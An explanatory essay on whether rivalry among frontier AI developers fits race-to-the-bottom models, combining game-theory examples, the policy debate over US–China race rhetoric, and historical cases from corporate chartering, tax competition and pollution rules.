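# Does competition between AI developers fit race-to-the-bottom models?

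## What does it mean to say that AI developers are in a race to the bottom?

A race to the bottom is competition in which each party lowers its standards because its rivals do or may do so, leaving all of them worse off than if they had all kept their standards. The phrase comes from American corporate law, where it described states that loosened their rules to attract companies. People now apply it to artificial intelligence, mostly to frontier developers, the handful of companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. Here, the standards are these companies' safeguards, meaning anything they do to reduce the harm a model may cause, such as testing it, securing it against theft, monitoring its use, limiting who can have it, or delaying its release.

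The claim that AI developers are in a race to the bottom has two parts: they are racing, and the race leads them to lower their safeguards. Each part needs to be tested separately, because companies can race without lowering their safeguards and can have poor safeguards for other reasons.

### Race, arms race, race to the bottom

In the mildest sense, people mean that developers compete to be first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, define a technological race as a competition in which the largest reward goes to the first company to develop the technology. People discussing AI often imagine a finish line, usually a machine that matches people at most mental work, but Askell and colleagues also consider a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead and may never win permanently.

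People can race even when racing does not serve them. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines a room of champions playing aggressive chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Companies hurrying towards a technology that might turn on its owners could be making a similar mistake. This matters because calling something a race to the bottom is a claim about incentives. If companies were going fast only by mistake, pointing out the mistake might be enough to stop them.

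An arms race is a contest in which states build up weapons because their rivals do. The idea became prominent in the late 19th century, when Britain and its European competitors fought for naval supremacy, according to CEPA's *AI and Arms Races*. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats a military arms race and a corporate race as two parts of one "AI race". The two have something in common, but a state that falls behind fears for its security, while a company that falls behind loses customers and investors. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) argues that even military competition in AI does not meet the traditional definition of an arms race. He still worries that belief in an arms race will lead competitors to cut corners on testing.

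Saying that AI developers are in a race to the bottom means that competition is pushing their safeguards below the level they would choose if they could decide together. Rapid development alone does not establish this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, acknowledges that developers may each act reasonably and still produce a less safe result, but adds that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome.

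### The companies and what they compete for

OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, makes Claude. Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also build frontier models.

Revenue is the easiest prize to measure, but OpenAI and Anthropic count it differently. Anthropic books the full value of certain sales through cloud providers, while OpenAI books only its own share of certain partner sales, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports third-quarter 2026 revenue of $10 billion for OpenAI, a figure from an unnamed source, and about $17 billion for Anthropic. Still, the order has been unstable, because OpenAI was the larger company until Anthropic overtook it (You and Bye, *An update on AI's most important number*, 2026).

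Developers also compete for investors. In November 2026 Anthropic offered shares to the public at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion, while OpenAI was raising money privately at $1.25 trillion. Much of the industry's money goes into computing power. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft together had $230 billion of capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Developers also compete for users, for the lead in capability, and for research staff, whom a leading company can hire early but may struggle to find later.

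People in the industry disagree about which of these measures shows who is winning. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026) reports that Vinod Khosla, one of OpenAI's earliest investors, dismisses Anthropic's lead in sales and prefers to count tokens, the small units of text that models process.

First-mover advantage, the lasting gain from building or releasing a model before rivals do, makes these prizes worth hurrying for. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) give several sources of this advantage in *AI Safety and Competition*. Early users supply prompts and corrections that improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. A developer with a better model in-house can use it to write code for the next one and so pull further ahead. Customers find it hard to switch once they have built their work around one company's system or its AI assistant has learned their habits. The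 advantage is not guaranteed, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Askell and colleagues concede that entering later has been the better position in many markets.

### Why a company might cut safeguards it would like to keep

The idea of a race to the bottom depends partly on external harm, which is the damage from an unsafe model that falls on people other than its developer. Choi and colleagues measure it as the total damage to society minus what the developer has to pay. A developer that pays for only a tenth of the damage from an accident has a weak reason to prevent it.

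But external harm would be there with only one developer in the world. To see what rivalry adds, take two developers, A and B, who share a market worth 10. If both keep their safeguards, or both cut them, they arrive together and take 5 each. If only one cuts, it arrives first and takes 8, leaving 2. Each cut also brings a risk of accidents, with an expected cost of 1 to each developer and 6 to the public. (The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for the main point.)

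| | B keeps safeguards | B cuts safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps safeguards | A gets 5, B gets 5; public loses 0 | A gets 1, B gets 7; public loses 6 |
| A cuts safeguards | A gets 7, B gets 1; public loses 6 | A gets 3, B gets 3; public loses 12 |

If B keeps its safeguards, A gets 5 by keeping its own and 7 by cutting them. If B cuts, A gets 1 by keeping and 3 by cutting. A does better by cutting either way. The same is true for B, so both cut and get 3 each, when they could have had 5 each by keeping their safeguards.

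Game theorists call a set of choices an equilibrium if no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Here the only equilibrium is for both parties to cut. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting (here, cutting) whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Trust does not help, because A gains by cutting even when it is certain that B will not. In a stag hunt, by contrast, each party would cooperate if it were sure the other would.

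The dilemma depends on the numbers, and fairly ordinary changes remove it. If being first were worth less, so that a developer that cut safeguards alone took under 6 of the 10, each developer would do better to keep its safeguards whatever the other did. Or if a court made each developer pay the full 8 in damage from its own cut, a developer that cut alone would end up with 0 instead of 7.

A table like this also leaves out important features of real competition. Companies can cut a little or a lot, they may cut without meaning to, and they compete with each other repeatedly. Askell and colleagues warn that one-shot games make the outlook seem worse than it is, because parties who interact repeatedly can reward restraint and punish a lack of it.

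### Below what, and how far down?

"Too low" needs a baseline, and there are two candidates.

One baseline is what the developers would jointly choose. In the table, their combined takings are 10 if both keep their safeguards, 8 if one cuts them and 6 if both do, so they would jointly choose to keep them. Using this baseline, Choi and colleagues call early release a race to the bottom when it departs from what would maximise the firms' joint profit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) similarly compares racing laboratories with a common rule that serves all of them best.

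The other baseline is what would be best for society, including customers and bystanders. Gan states that his common rule is not a social optimum, because it leaves out the gains to consumers and the losses to everyone outside the laboratories. The two baselines can favor opposite choices. If we change one number in the table, so that each cut gives the public a net gain of 3 (from having useful products sooner, say) instead of a loss of 6, the developers still face their dilemma. But the total for everyone is now 12 if both cut and 10 if neither does, so society should want them to race. This is roughly what happens in a price war, which hurts the sellers and mostly helps the buyers. As Askell and colleagues explain, a race to the bottom on safety is bad for both the companies and the public if it leaves safety below both baselines.

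Nor do the baselines coincide when there is no competition. Choi and colleagues work this out for a single developer. Set its profit from a safe model at 1, the benefit to consumers at C, and the damage to society from an unsafe one at D. The developer's choice of when to release matches society's if its liability L satisfies

L = D / (1 + C)

If consumers gain 3 for every 1 of profit, the developer should pay a quarter of the damage, because it collects only a quarter of the total benefit. If it pays less, it will release AI systems too readily even without rivals. Showing a race to the bottom therefore requires evidence that a developer with weak safeguards would have stronger ones if its rivals had them too.

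In a race to the bottom, safety need not fall to zero. Pharmaceutical companies also gain from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues think they avoid a race to the bottom on product safety because regulation, liability and market forces have raised the "bottom" to a level that regulators and buyers generally accept. Without such constraints, Askell and colleagues think, AI companies could keep cutting safety precautions until winning was barely worth it to the winner. Even then, some safeguards would probably survive, because a model that leaks its customers' data or breaks their software is hard to sell. So developers who publish tests and employ safety researchers might still be in a race to the bottom, if they would do much more of both without the competition.

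### Competitive pressure

Rivalry puts more pressure on some competitors than on others. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, defines competitive pressure as how much a party's chance of winning rises with each additional unit it invests in winning, while its rival's investment stays the same.

How tempted a developer is to move money from safeguards to speed depends on how much the move would raise its chance of being first, multiplied by the value of the prize. Suppose the developer moves $100 million. If it is level with its rival, its chance might rise from 50% to 60%. If it is far ahead, its chance might rise only from 98% to 98.5%, and if it is far behind, from 1% to 1.5%. If luck decides the outcome, the move makes no difference. Even level rivals can have little reason to cut safeguards if the prize is small.

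The number of competitors is therefore a poor guide to the pressure each one faces, because one close rival may put more pressure on a developer than five distant ones.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This is consistent with Dafoe, because his flat stretch applies to parties too far behind for effort to matter, while unsafe development in the experiment offered a way to catch up. The result suggests that pressure may be greater on a party slightly behind than on one slightly ahead, a difference that a simple model of evenly matched rivals would leave out.

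### Six conditions

Put together, the claim that AI developers are in a race to the bottom needs roughly the following to be true.

1. Safeguards cost speed or money. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, build their model on this trade-off: resources that a firm spends on speed are not available for safety. Safety work may still help a product along, so long as it helps less than the same money would elsewhere. Dafoe suggests reserving the word "safety" for the part that does not help a developer compete, since competition will supply the rest.

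2. Much of the harm falls on others. On one view this is the whole problem, because competition would not cause an undesirable loss of safety if an unsafe model endangered only its developer and its customers. Dafoe thinks external harm makes the race much worse but that a race can start without it. He compares an all-pay auction, where every bidder pays its bid and only one gets the prize. Bidders there burn money to keep up with each other, and a developer might take on risk to itself in the same way.

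3. Being ahead pays well. The lead must bring enough in users, revenue, investment or further progress to outweigh what the developer itself stands to lose from an accident.

4. Buyers cannot see safety, or do not pay for it. If customers could compare the risks of two models and cared about the difference, the safer developer would gain sales, and competition would push safeguards up. Askell and colleagues compare aviation software, whose safety passengers cannot judge for themselves.

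5. No binding rule sets a floor. A rule binds if a regulator or court can make breaking it cost more than it gains. With a floor in place developers may still race, but only down to the floor.

6. Each party would accept restraint if the others did. A company that wants to go at full speed whatever its rivals do may be dangerous, but its rivals are not the reason, and an agreement among them would not slow it down. The claim is about companies of the sort that UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes in its account of the same model: they may prefer a slower and safer race, and find it difficult to slow down on their own.

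## Who uses the race framing in AI policy, and to argue for what?

Much of the policy debate is about the last of these conditions, whether rivals would accept restraint if everyone else did. Campaigners who think AI companies would accept it want governments to bind them all with rules. American officials who think China would not accept it oppose such rules, because they expect China to take the lead while American companies comply. A smaller group, mostly academics, worries that talking about a race helps cause one.

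### If no company can stop alone

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in 2023. The letter described AI laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race" and called on all of them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, which makes sense if the problem is a race, because a company that stops needs to know that its rivals have stopped too.

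More than 30,000 people signed, but the laboratories did not pause. Six months later Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told The Guardian that many corporate leaders had privately wanted to pause but were "trapped in this race to the bottom against each other". He concluded that no company could pause alone. This is fairly weak evidence of what the executives wanted, because Tegmark was reporting private conversations, and an executive talking to a safety campaigner has an obvious reason to sound willing.

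A 2026 opinion piece in Financial Express uses the race framing to argue for regulation. It describes a hypothetical in which OpenAI gives its next model another six months of safety tests while Anthropic and Google continue at full speed. OpenAI could lose its lead, but if the law required the same tests of every frontier developer, it could delay without giving the others an advantage. The piece also acknowledges that expensive compliance could keep smaller companies out of the market. Some company leaders now make a similar case. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has supported mandatory testing, and both Anthropic and OpenAI suggested a coordinated slowdown in June 2026, though according to Daily Sabah, critics attributed this to marketing or a wish to sideline competitors.

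By 2026 Tegmark had become less sympathetic to the AI companies. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he says in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. He argues that they stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

This is an important change to the argument. In the two-developer table above, neither developer can alter the payoffs. Real companies lobby over the rules they compete under, so they have some say in whether they stay trapped. A company that truly wants to slow down and cannot do so alone should welcome a rule that binds all its rivals. Its lobbying is therefore better evidence of what it wants than anything its executives tell campaigners in private. (It isn't conclusive evidence. A company might oppose a particular bill because the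 bill is badly drafted, or because its most dangerous rival is in another country.)

### If China will not stop

American fears of losing to China date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how companies used those fears. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), testified to the US Senate after a scandal over his company's handling of personal data, and warned that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have made developers test powerful models before release. According to the website, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

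The same argument is now official policy. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by saying that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) compares this statement with public opinion. Vice President JD Vance warned at a summit in Paris earlier that year that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites this warning alongside OpenAI's March 2025 advice to the government, which described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Congress considered but did not pass a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said America needed to avoid losing the race.

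In May 2026 President Trump called off an executive order on AI a few hours before he was due to sign it. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). Technology billionaires had lobbied him not to sign, according to a second Fortune article. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) describes the order as "a voluntary framework" under which companies would share new models with the government before releasing them. So officials have cited the race with China to argue against voluntary measures as well as binding ones.

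Abiri, a legal scholar, calls this position the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it assumes that a lead won by moving fast will last, that regulation slows developers enough to matter, and that the extra speed does more for national security than the lost oversight would have done.

Abiri rejects all three. He argues against the idea of a lasting lead by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But an official who favors speed could cite the same figure as a reason to hurry, if even a brief lead would be decisive. Which reading is right depends on how much a few months' lead is worth. Abiri's argument about the cost of regulation relies partly on environmental law, where strict standards did not destroy the car industry. That is a reasonable precedent, but car makers were not trying to beat each other to a technology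 that might speed up its own development.

Supporters of common rules and people who fear them can agree on almost everything about how a race works. Their main disagreement is over who the other racer is. An American law can restrain OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at once, so if each worries mainly about the other two, the law removes the reason to cut safeguards. But the law does not bind a laboratory in China. If that laboratory is close behind, American companies would have to slow down alone, which Tegmark said no company could do.

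People also invoke the race with China for purposes that have little to do with safety rules. Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, cited it while urging the Pentagon to spend more on AI, and both companies won large defence contracts. Transformer reports that OpenAI's advice to the government mentioned China more than 30 times in support of policies including faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules. Researchers at the AI Now Institute also find the argument in disputes over antitrust and data privacy.

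People who accept the race framing disagree about export controls. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, warning that it "could surpass us economically and militarily". Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls the controls misguided and holds that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both positions suit the companies that hold them, because Nvidia wants customers and Anthropic would rather not have well-equipped competitors. A self-interested argument may still be correct. But if the claim that America is in a race with China can support both selling it chips and refusing to, then both arguments depend mostly on other claims.

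### If talk of a race helps to create one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguish the risks of describing AI development as a race from the risks of actually racing. The debate tends to conflate the two, but the description can do harm even if nobody is racing.

One argument is that describing AI development as a race can itself do harm, because people who believe they are in a race come to see precautions as obstacles and other research groups as opponents. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which draws on Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, warns that researchers may then drop ethical considerations as "impediments", and that dialogue between research groups and companies becomes less likely. Chatham House (2023), a British foreign-policy institute, raises the possibility that governments will keep their ethical principles but come to value them as a means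 of getting ahead. *Yellow Techno-Peril* identifies anti-Chinese racial rhetoric in the way people talk about the contest, a harm that can occur whether or not there is a race.

A government that expects its rival to rush has a reason to rush first. If it does, it confirms the rival's own fears. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the story of a US–China race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because believing it could make it true.

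Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh then discuss the harms of a real race, in particular an incentive to cut corners on safety and governance and a greater risk of conflict. The corner-cutting is what a race-to-the-bottom model describes. They suggest researchers could help by finding other ways to frame the development of powerful AI, ones that encourage collaboration.

How could talk have such an effect if the incentives stay the same? The two-developer table gives an answer. Leave the payoffs as they were, except that a developer that cuts its safeguards alone now gets 4 instead of 7, perhaps because customers punish it. Keeping safeguards now pays if the other developer keeps its own (5 against 4), which makes the game a stag hunt. If A believes that B will keep its safeguards with probability p, A's expected payoffs are:

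Keeping: 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p

Cutting: 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p

Keeping is better for A when p, its confidence that B will also keep, is above two-thirds. Suppose A starts out 80% confident, which makes keeping worth 4.2 and cutting 3.8. After a year of speeches about ruthless competitors, A's confidence falls to 50%. Keeping is then worth 3 and cutting 3.5, so A cuts. B has heard the same speeches and also cuts, so the claim that competitors are ruthless becomes self-fulfilling.

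With the original payoff of 7, A cuts whatever it believes about B, so the speeches don't change its choice. Talk can therefore start a race only where mutual restraint was already possible. Which set of payoffs is closer to the truth for AI developers is a separate question. Critics of race rhetoric should also worry about the pause letter as well as the White House, because the phrase "out-of-control race" is unlikely to raise one developer's confidence in another.

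The evidence that race rhetoric fuels competition is mostly anecdotal. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant told her meeting that the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The remark is relevant because it describes American rhetoric weakening the case for restraint in China, but it is only one remark at one meeting. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that the rhetoric partly reflects real changes, such as research groups competing for scarce talent and China announcing its ambitions, so some of it must be a result of the competition that critics say it causes.

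### How common is the framing, and does it change minds?

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched more than seven million news articles from 2012 to 2020 for four ways of presenting AI: as a competition, as killer robots, as a gold rush and as the end of work. Competition was the most common. CSET's companion study, *Mainframes*, found that the French and Russian governments used the competition frame to motivate people more often than any other institutions outside the United States.

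*Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach) compares 81 official documents that the United States, China and the European Union published between 2016 and mid-2023. All three treat competition as unavoidable, but their goals differ. American documents focus on winning the race, or at least not losing it, and stress military superiority. Chinese documents put more weight on economic and social development, although China also aims to catch up with the United States and eventually pass it. The EU is content to be one leader among others. *A 'New Arms Race'?* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) found a comparable difference in the press, with the *Washington Post* more critical of AI and Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post* presenting it as a source of growth and global influence.

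Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, is the most useful of these studies on who benefits from the framing. Stone collected 300,000 words of talk about AI from politicians, officials, companies, campaigners, academics and the public in the EU, the UK and the US. Industry speakers very consistently described AI as a journey and a race, while campaigners and academics switched between many different framings. This fits the charge that companies promote the race story, though the consistency could also mean that they believe it.

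Counting phrases does not show whether they persuade anyone. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 survey report by the research organization GovAI, comes closest to testing this with an experiment. All the American respondents first read that an AI arms race between the US and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles, assigned at random. One urged the US to invest heavily to stay ahead of China, another warned that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, and the third added an appeal to common humanity to the same warning. Respondents then said whether they agreed that the US should invest more in military AI and that it should work hard to cooperate with China.

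The articles mostly made little difference, but the plain warning about war reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%. Respondents also saw less conflict between the two policies than the debate suggests. They tended to agree weakly with both, and their answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

Everyone in the GovAI experiment had already read about an arms race, so it compared different messages about a race and had no group that heard nothing of one. Its results therefore don't show that race talk has no effect. GovAI also didn't ask participants about regulating companies. There appears to be no published experiment that gives a race framing to some people, withholds it from others, and then measures support for AI regulation. Claims that the framing turns the public against rules are untested for now.

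Opinion polls give some reason to doubt them. In RAND's survey of 2,000 Americans in spring 2025, 72% rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. Only 22% of the 3,488 adults Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed in June 2026 considered it not too important or not at all important. Yet Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters in an April 2026 survey, when forced to choose, preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll with a similar result, although a coalition of artists that campaigns for AI guardrails commissioned the poll. Many Americans seem to think there is an AI race worth winning, but not that winning it requires giving up safety rules.

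### Who is racing, and towards what?

Members of Congress now routinely use the phrase "AI arms race with China." In *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*, Mollenkamp quotes Blake Moore, a Republican member who worries that his colleagues keep repeating it without a strategy. Part of the difficulty is that people who use the phrase rarely specify who is racing or what would count as winning.

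The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two races, one among a handful of companies and another between two superpowers, both barely under control. According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the race is in practice among "predominantly US-headquartered companies" trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people. If that is right, warnings about China draw attention away from the rivals that American developers actually watch.

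It is also unclear what would count as winning. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). But David Sacks, while he was Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is a goal about exports. The choice of goal matters for safety because a race to sell reliable products gives developers some reason to test them, whereas a race to reach AGI first might seem to justify almost any shortcut.

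China's government has not clearly accepted the American race framing. Its main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy, according to Transformer. Its latest five-year plan says only that China will "explore development paths" towards general AI. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

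I would not lean too hard on that.

 

The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI. Chinese laboratories may be spending less than American ones partly because they have fewer advanced chips and less money, so they could race harder if they had more chips.

The American companies are more willing to accept that they are racing. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has warned that "race conditions" can lead to reckless decisions. Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that in September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining (the first and most expensive stage of building a model) at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the two companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". In June 2026 OpenAI predicted that AI systems would be able to design and train their successors by March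 2028, and treated this as a goal. But Anthropic called the same development plausible but uncertain, and warned that people could lose control of it.

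## When do governments that compete for business lower their standards?

People accused governments of racing to the bottom long before they accused AI developers of it. A government that wants factories, investment or tax revenue can attract businesses by asking less of them, and other governments may then feel they have to do the same. Lawyers and economists have argued for decades about how often this happens, and they have worked out in some detail the conditions under which competition lowers standards.

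### How New York gave up its limits on companies

In 1933 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Florida chain-store tax that charged companies more per store the more stores they owned. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. In his opinion, reprinted as *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis* (1933), he explained why a state might reasonably fear large corporations and described how the states had stopped limiting the size of corporations.

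A company needs a charter from a state, and for much of the 19th century states granted charters on strict terms. New York capped a company's capital at $2 million until 1881. Charters generally expired after 20, 30 or 50 years, and a company usually could not own shares in another company. New Jersey was the first state to let companies in general own such shares. It also let companies with New Jersey charters do all their business elsewhere, so a New York firm could get a New Jersey charter without moving.

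New York responded in 1890 by removing its cap on capital and letting some companies own shares in others, but companies kept leaving. In 1892 the governor approved a special charter for General Electric, modelled on New Jersey's law, because the company would otherwise have gone to New Jersey. The state loosened its general law later that year. Even so, the seven largest trusts of 1904, with combined capital of more than $2.5 billion, all had New Jersey charters.

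According to Brandeis, the big industrial states had decided that their limits were futile, because a company that disliked them could get a charter and pay its fees elsewhere. The states had not come to think the limits were bad. "The race was one not of diligence but of laxity," he wrote. The phrase "race to the bottom," often credited to him, came later. New Jersey's experience supports his account. When Governor Woodrow Wilson tightened the state's laws, companies turned to Delaware, which had copied the earlier, looser ones.

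William Cary, a law professor who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, made the phrase "race to the bottom" famous in 1974. By then 606 of the 1,505 companies on the New York Stock Exchange had Delaware charters, and services to corporations brought in about a quarter of the state's revenue, according to *Delaware as Demon* (Loewenstein, 2000). Managers decide where a company incorporates, so Cary expected Delaware's legislature and courts to favor managers over shareholders, and to match any state that offered managers better terms. He wanted the federal government to set minimum standards.

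### Why investors might punish bad law

Ralph Winter, then a law professor, replied in 1977 that the same competition should improve the law. Suppose a company incorporated in Delaware plans to sell a million shares that would be worth $100 each under good law. If investors think Delaware lets managers waste or pocket a tenth of the value, they will pay only $90 a share, and the company will raise $90 million instead of $100 million. Competitors with better charters will raise money more cheaply. The company's share price will fall until someone buys the company and moves it to a state with better law. Managers who foresee this will choose a state whose law investors like, and states that want their business will have to supply such law. This would be a race to the top, in which a party gains by raising its standards and its rivals follow.

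Winter's argument works only if the people harmed by a bad law foresee the harm and pay less for the shares. It is weaker for laws that protect managers from takeovers, because these laws reduce the threat that is supposed to keep managers honest. It doesn't apply to people who never buy the shares, because they can't protect themselves by paying less. Winter's argument is therefore a better answer to Cary, who was worried about shareholders, than to Brandeis, who was also worried about shopkeepers, workers and a public that giant corporations might come to dominate.

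Loewenstein thinks both Cary and Winter exaggerate how much states compete. Most states care far more about where a company operates than about where it is chartered. Lawyers outside Delaware have little reason to fight for local charters, since they can set up a Delaware company from their own offices. If other states wanted Delaware's business, they would probably have built courts to rival its Chancery Court, which heard about 500 business cases a year and decided them promptly. When Loewenstein was writing, New York and a few other states were only experimenting with the idea or considering it. Delaware law also had not moved steadily against shareholders in the 25 years since Cary's article. Delaware may keep companies largely through good service.

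The federal government may also restrain Delaware. Roe (2003), in *Delaware's Competition*, argues that the state's main competitive pressure comes from Washington, which takes over the big issues or threatens to. A state that goes too far could lose its power to set the rules. *The Race to the Middle*, a law review article, cites this risk and companies' preference for familiar rules as reasons states adopt mainstream ones.

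### When competition between governments works well

The economist Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that competition between local governments can be good for everyone. Families move to the town whose taxes and services suit them best, so towns have to provide what people want at a reasonable price. Later economists extended the argument to firms. Wilson, in *Theories of Tax Competition*, surveys this work and the conditions it needs:

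- There are many jurisdictions, and none is big enough to change the terms on which people or firms will settle.
- Each can charge every resident and firm exactly what it costs to serve them.
- What one jurisdiction does has no side effects on the others.
- Governments act in the interests of the people they answer to.

Oates and Schwab's *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (1988) reaches a similar result for pollution. In its model, local officials choose a tax on capital and an environmental standard. Lowering either attracts industry, which raises wages. If the residents are all workers and decide by majority vote, they choose a zero tax on capital and clean up the air until any further improvement would cost more than it is worth to them. Competition doesn't distort their choice because the residents who gain from higher wages also bear the pollution.

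**Limited taxes.** Real governments cannot charge each firm the exact cost of serving it. They usually tax property, profits or capital instead. In the basic model that Wilson presents, each region pays for its public services with a tax, t, on every unit of capital. Investors can earn a return of r anywhere, so capital costs local firms r + t, and a higher tax drives some of it away. The region does best by spending up to the point where

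MB = MC / (1 − τε)

Here MB is the benefit of a little more public spending and MC is its cost. The tax makes up a share τ of the cost of capital, and ε is the percentage of capital that leaves when that cost rises by 1%. If τ is 0.2 and ε is 1, MB has to be 1.25 times MC. Officials will reject a school programme that brings $1.20 of benefit for each dollar it costs, because paying for it would drive capital away.

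But capital that leaves one region adds to the tax revenue of another. The model fixes the total amount of capital, so if identical regions all raised their taxes together, no capital would move and the programme would be worth funding everywhere. Acting alone, each region turns down programmes worth between $1 and $1.25 per dollar, which leaves them all worse off than if they had acted together. This is a race to the bottom, though one that stops well above zero. The race disappears if the tax only covers the cost of the services that businesses use, because a region then loses nothing when a business leaves.

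Taxes can distort pollution rules in the same way. If a town taxes capital, a new factory brings revenue as well as wages, which gives the town an extra reason to relax its environmental standard. Oates and Schwab also find distortions in towns with both workers and retirees, but whether the rules end up too strict or too lax seems to depend on who wins the vote. Retirees breathe the pollution but earn no wages from the factory, so they may want rules that are too strict for the town as a whole, while workers may want rules that are too lax.

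**Spillovers.** Suppose a factory would bring a state $10 million in wages and cause $16 million of damage, half of it downwind in the next state. The first state gains $10 million and loses $8 million, so it lets the factory in, although the two states together lose $6 million. It would do this even if the factory had nowhere else to go, so competition isn't the cause. But competition makes the problem worse, because a state that requires expensive filters may lose the factory to a neighbor upwind and get the smoke anyway.

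Having only a few large jurisdictions does not clearly push standards down. A large region can affect prices and returns on capital elsewhere, and Wilson shows that this leads regions to adopt policies that differ in inefficient ways. Taxes and public spending are not necessarily too low overall.

Competition can help when officials serve their own interests instead of their residents'. Wilson discusses a model in which such governments behave better because businesses are free to leave.

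The legal scholar Richard Revesz used this sort of theory in 1992 to attack a standard argument for federal pollution rules in America. He saw no general reason why states competing for industry should do worse than companies competing for customers. He also argued that if the federal government set a minimum standard for pollution, states would compete on something else, such as taxes or workplace safety. Swire, another legal scholar, accepts that critics found flaws in earlier claims about a race, but still expects significant failures if the federal government repealed its minimum environmental standards.

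Swire seems right that real American states don't meet the strict conditions for efficient competition, since they tax businesses and send pollution across their borders. But a model can show that standards will be too low without showing by how much, and a small distortion might not justify a federal rule. Revesz's point that states can compete in other ways is harder to dismiss, because setting a minimum for one standard can leave the competition intact and move it somewhere less visible.

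### How strict rules can spread

California has long set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and other states have adopted its limits. The political scientist David Vogel called this kind of tightening the "California effect", and contrasted it with the "Delaware effect", in which governments loosen their rules to attract business.

The California effect works through access to a large market. A carmaker that wants to sell in California has to meet the state's rules, and it may be cheaper to sell the cleaner car everywhere than to make two versions. Suppose the cleaner engine adds $200 to the cost of each car, and a separate production line for dirtier cars would cost $300 million a year. A company that sells a million cars a year outside California would save $200 million by using the dirtier engine in them, less than the cost of the extra line, so it sells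 the cleaner car everywhere. If it sold two million cars elsewhere, it would save $400 million and make both versions. A company that has already paid to adapt also has less reason to oppose strict rules in other states, and might welcome them if its competitors have not adapted.

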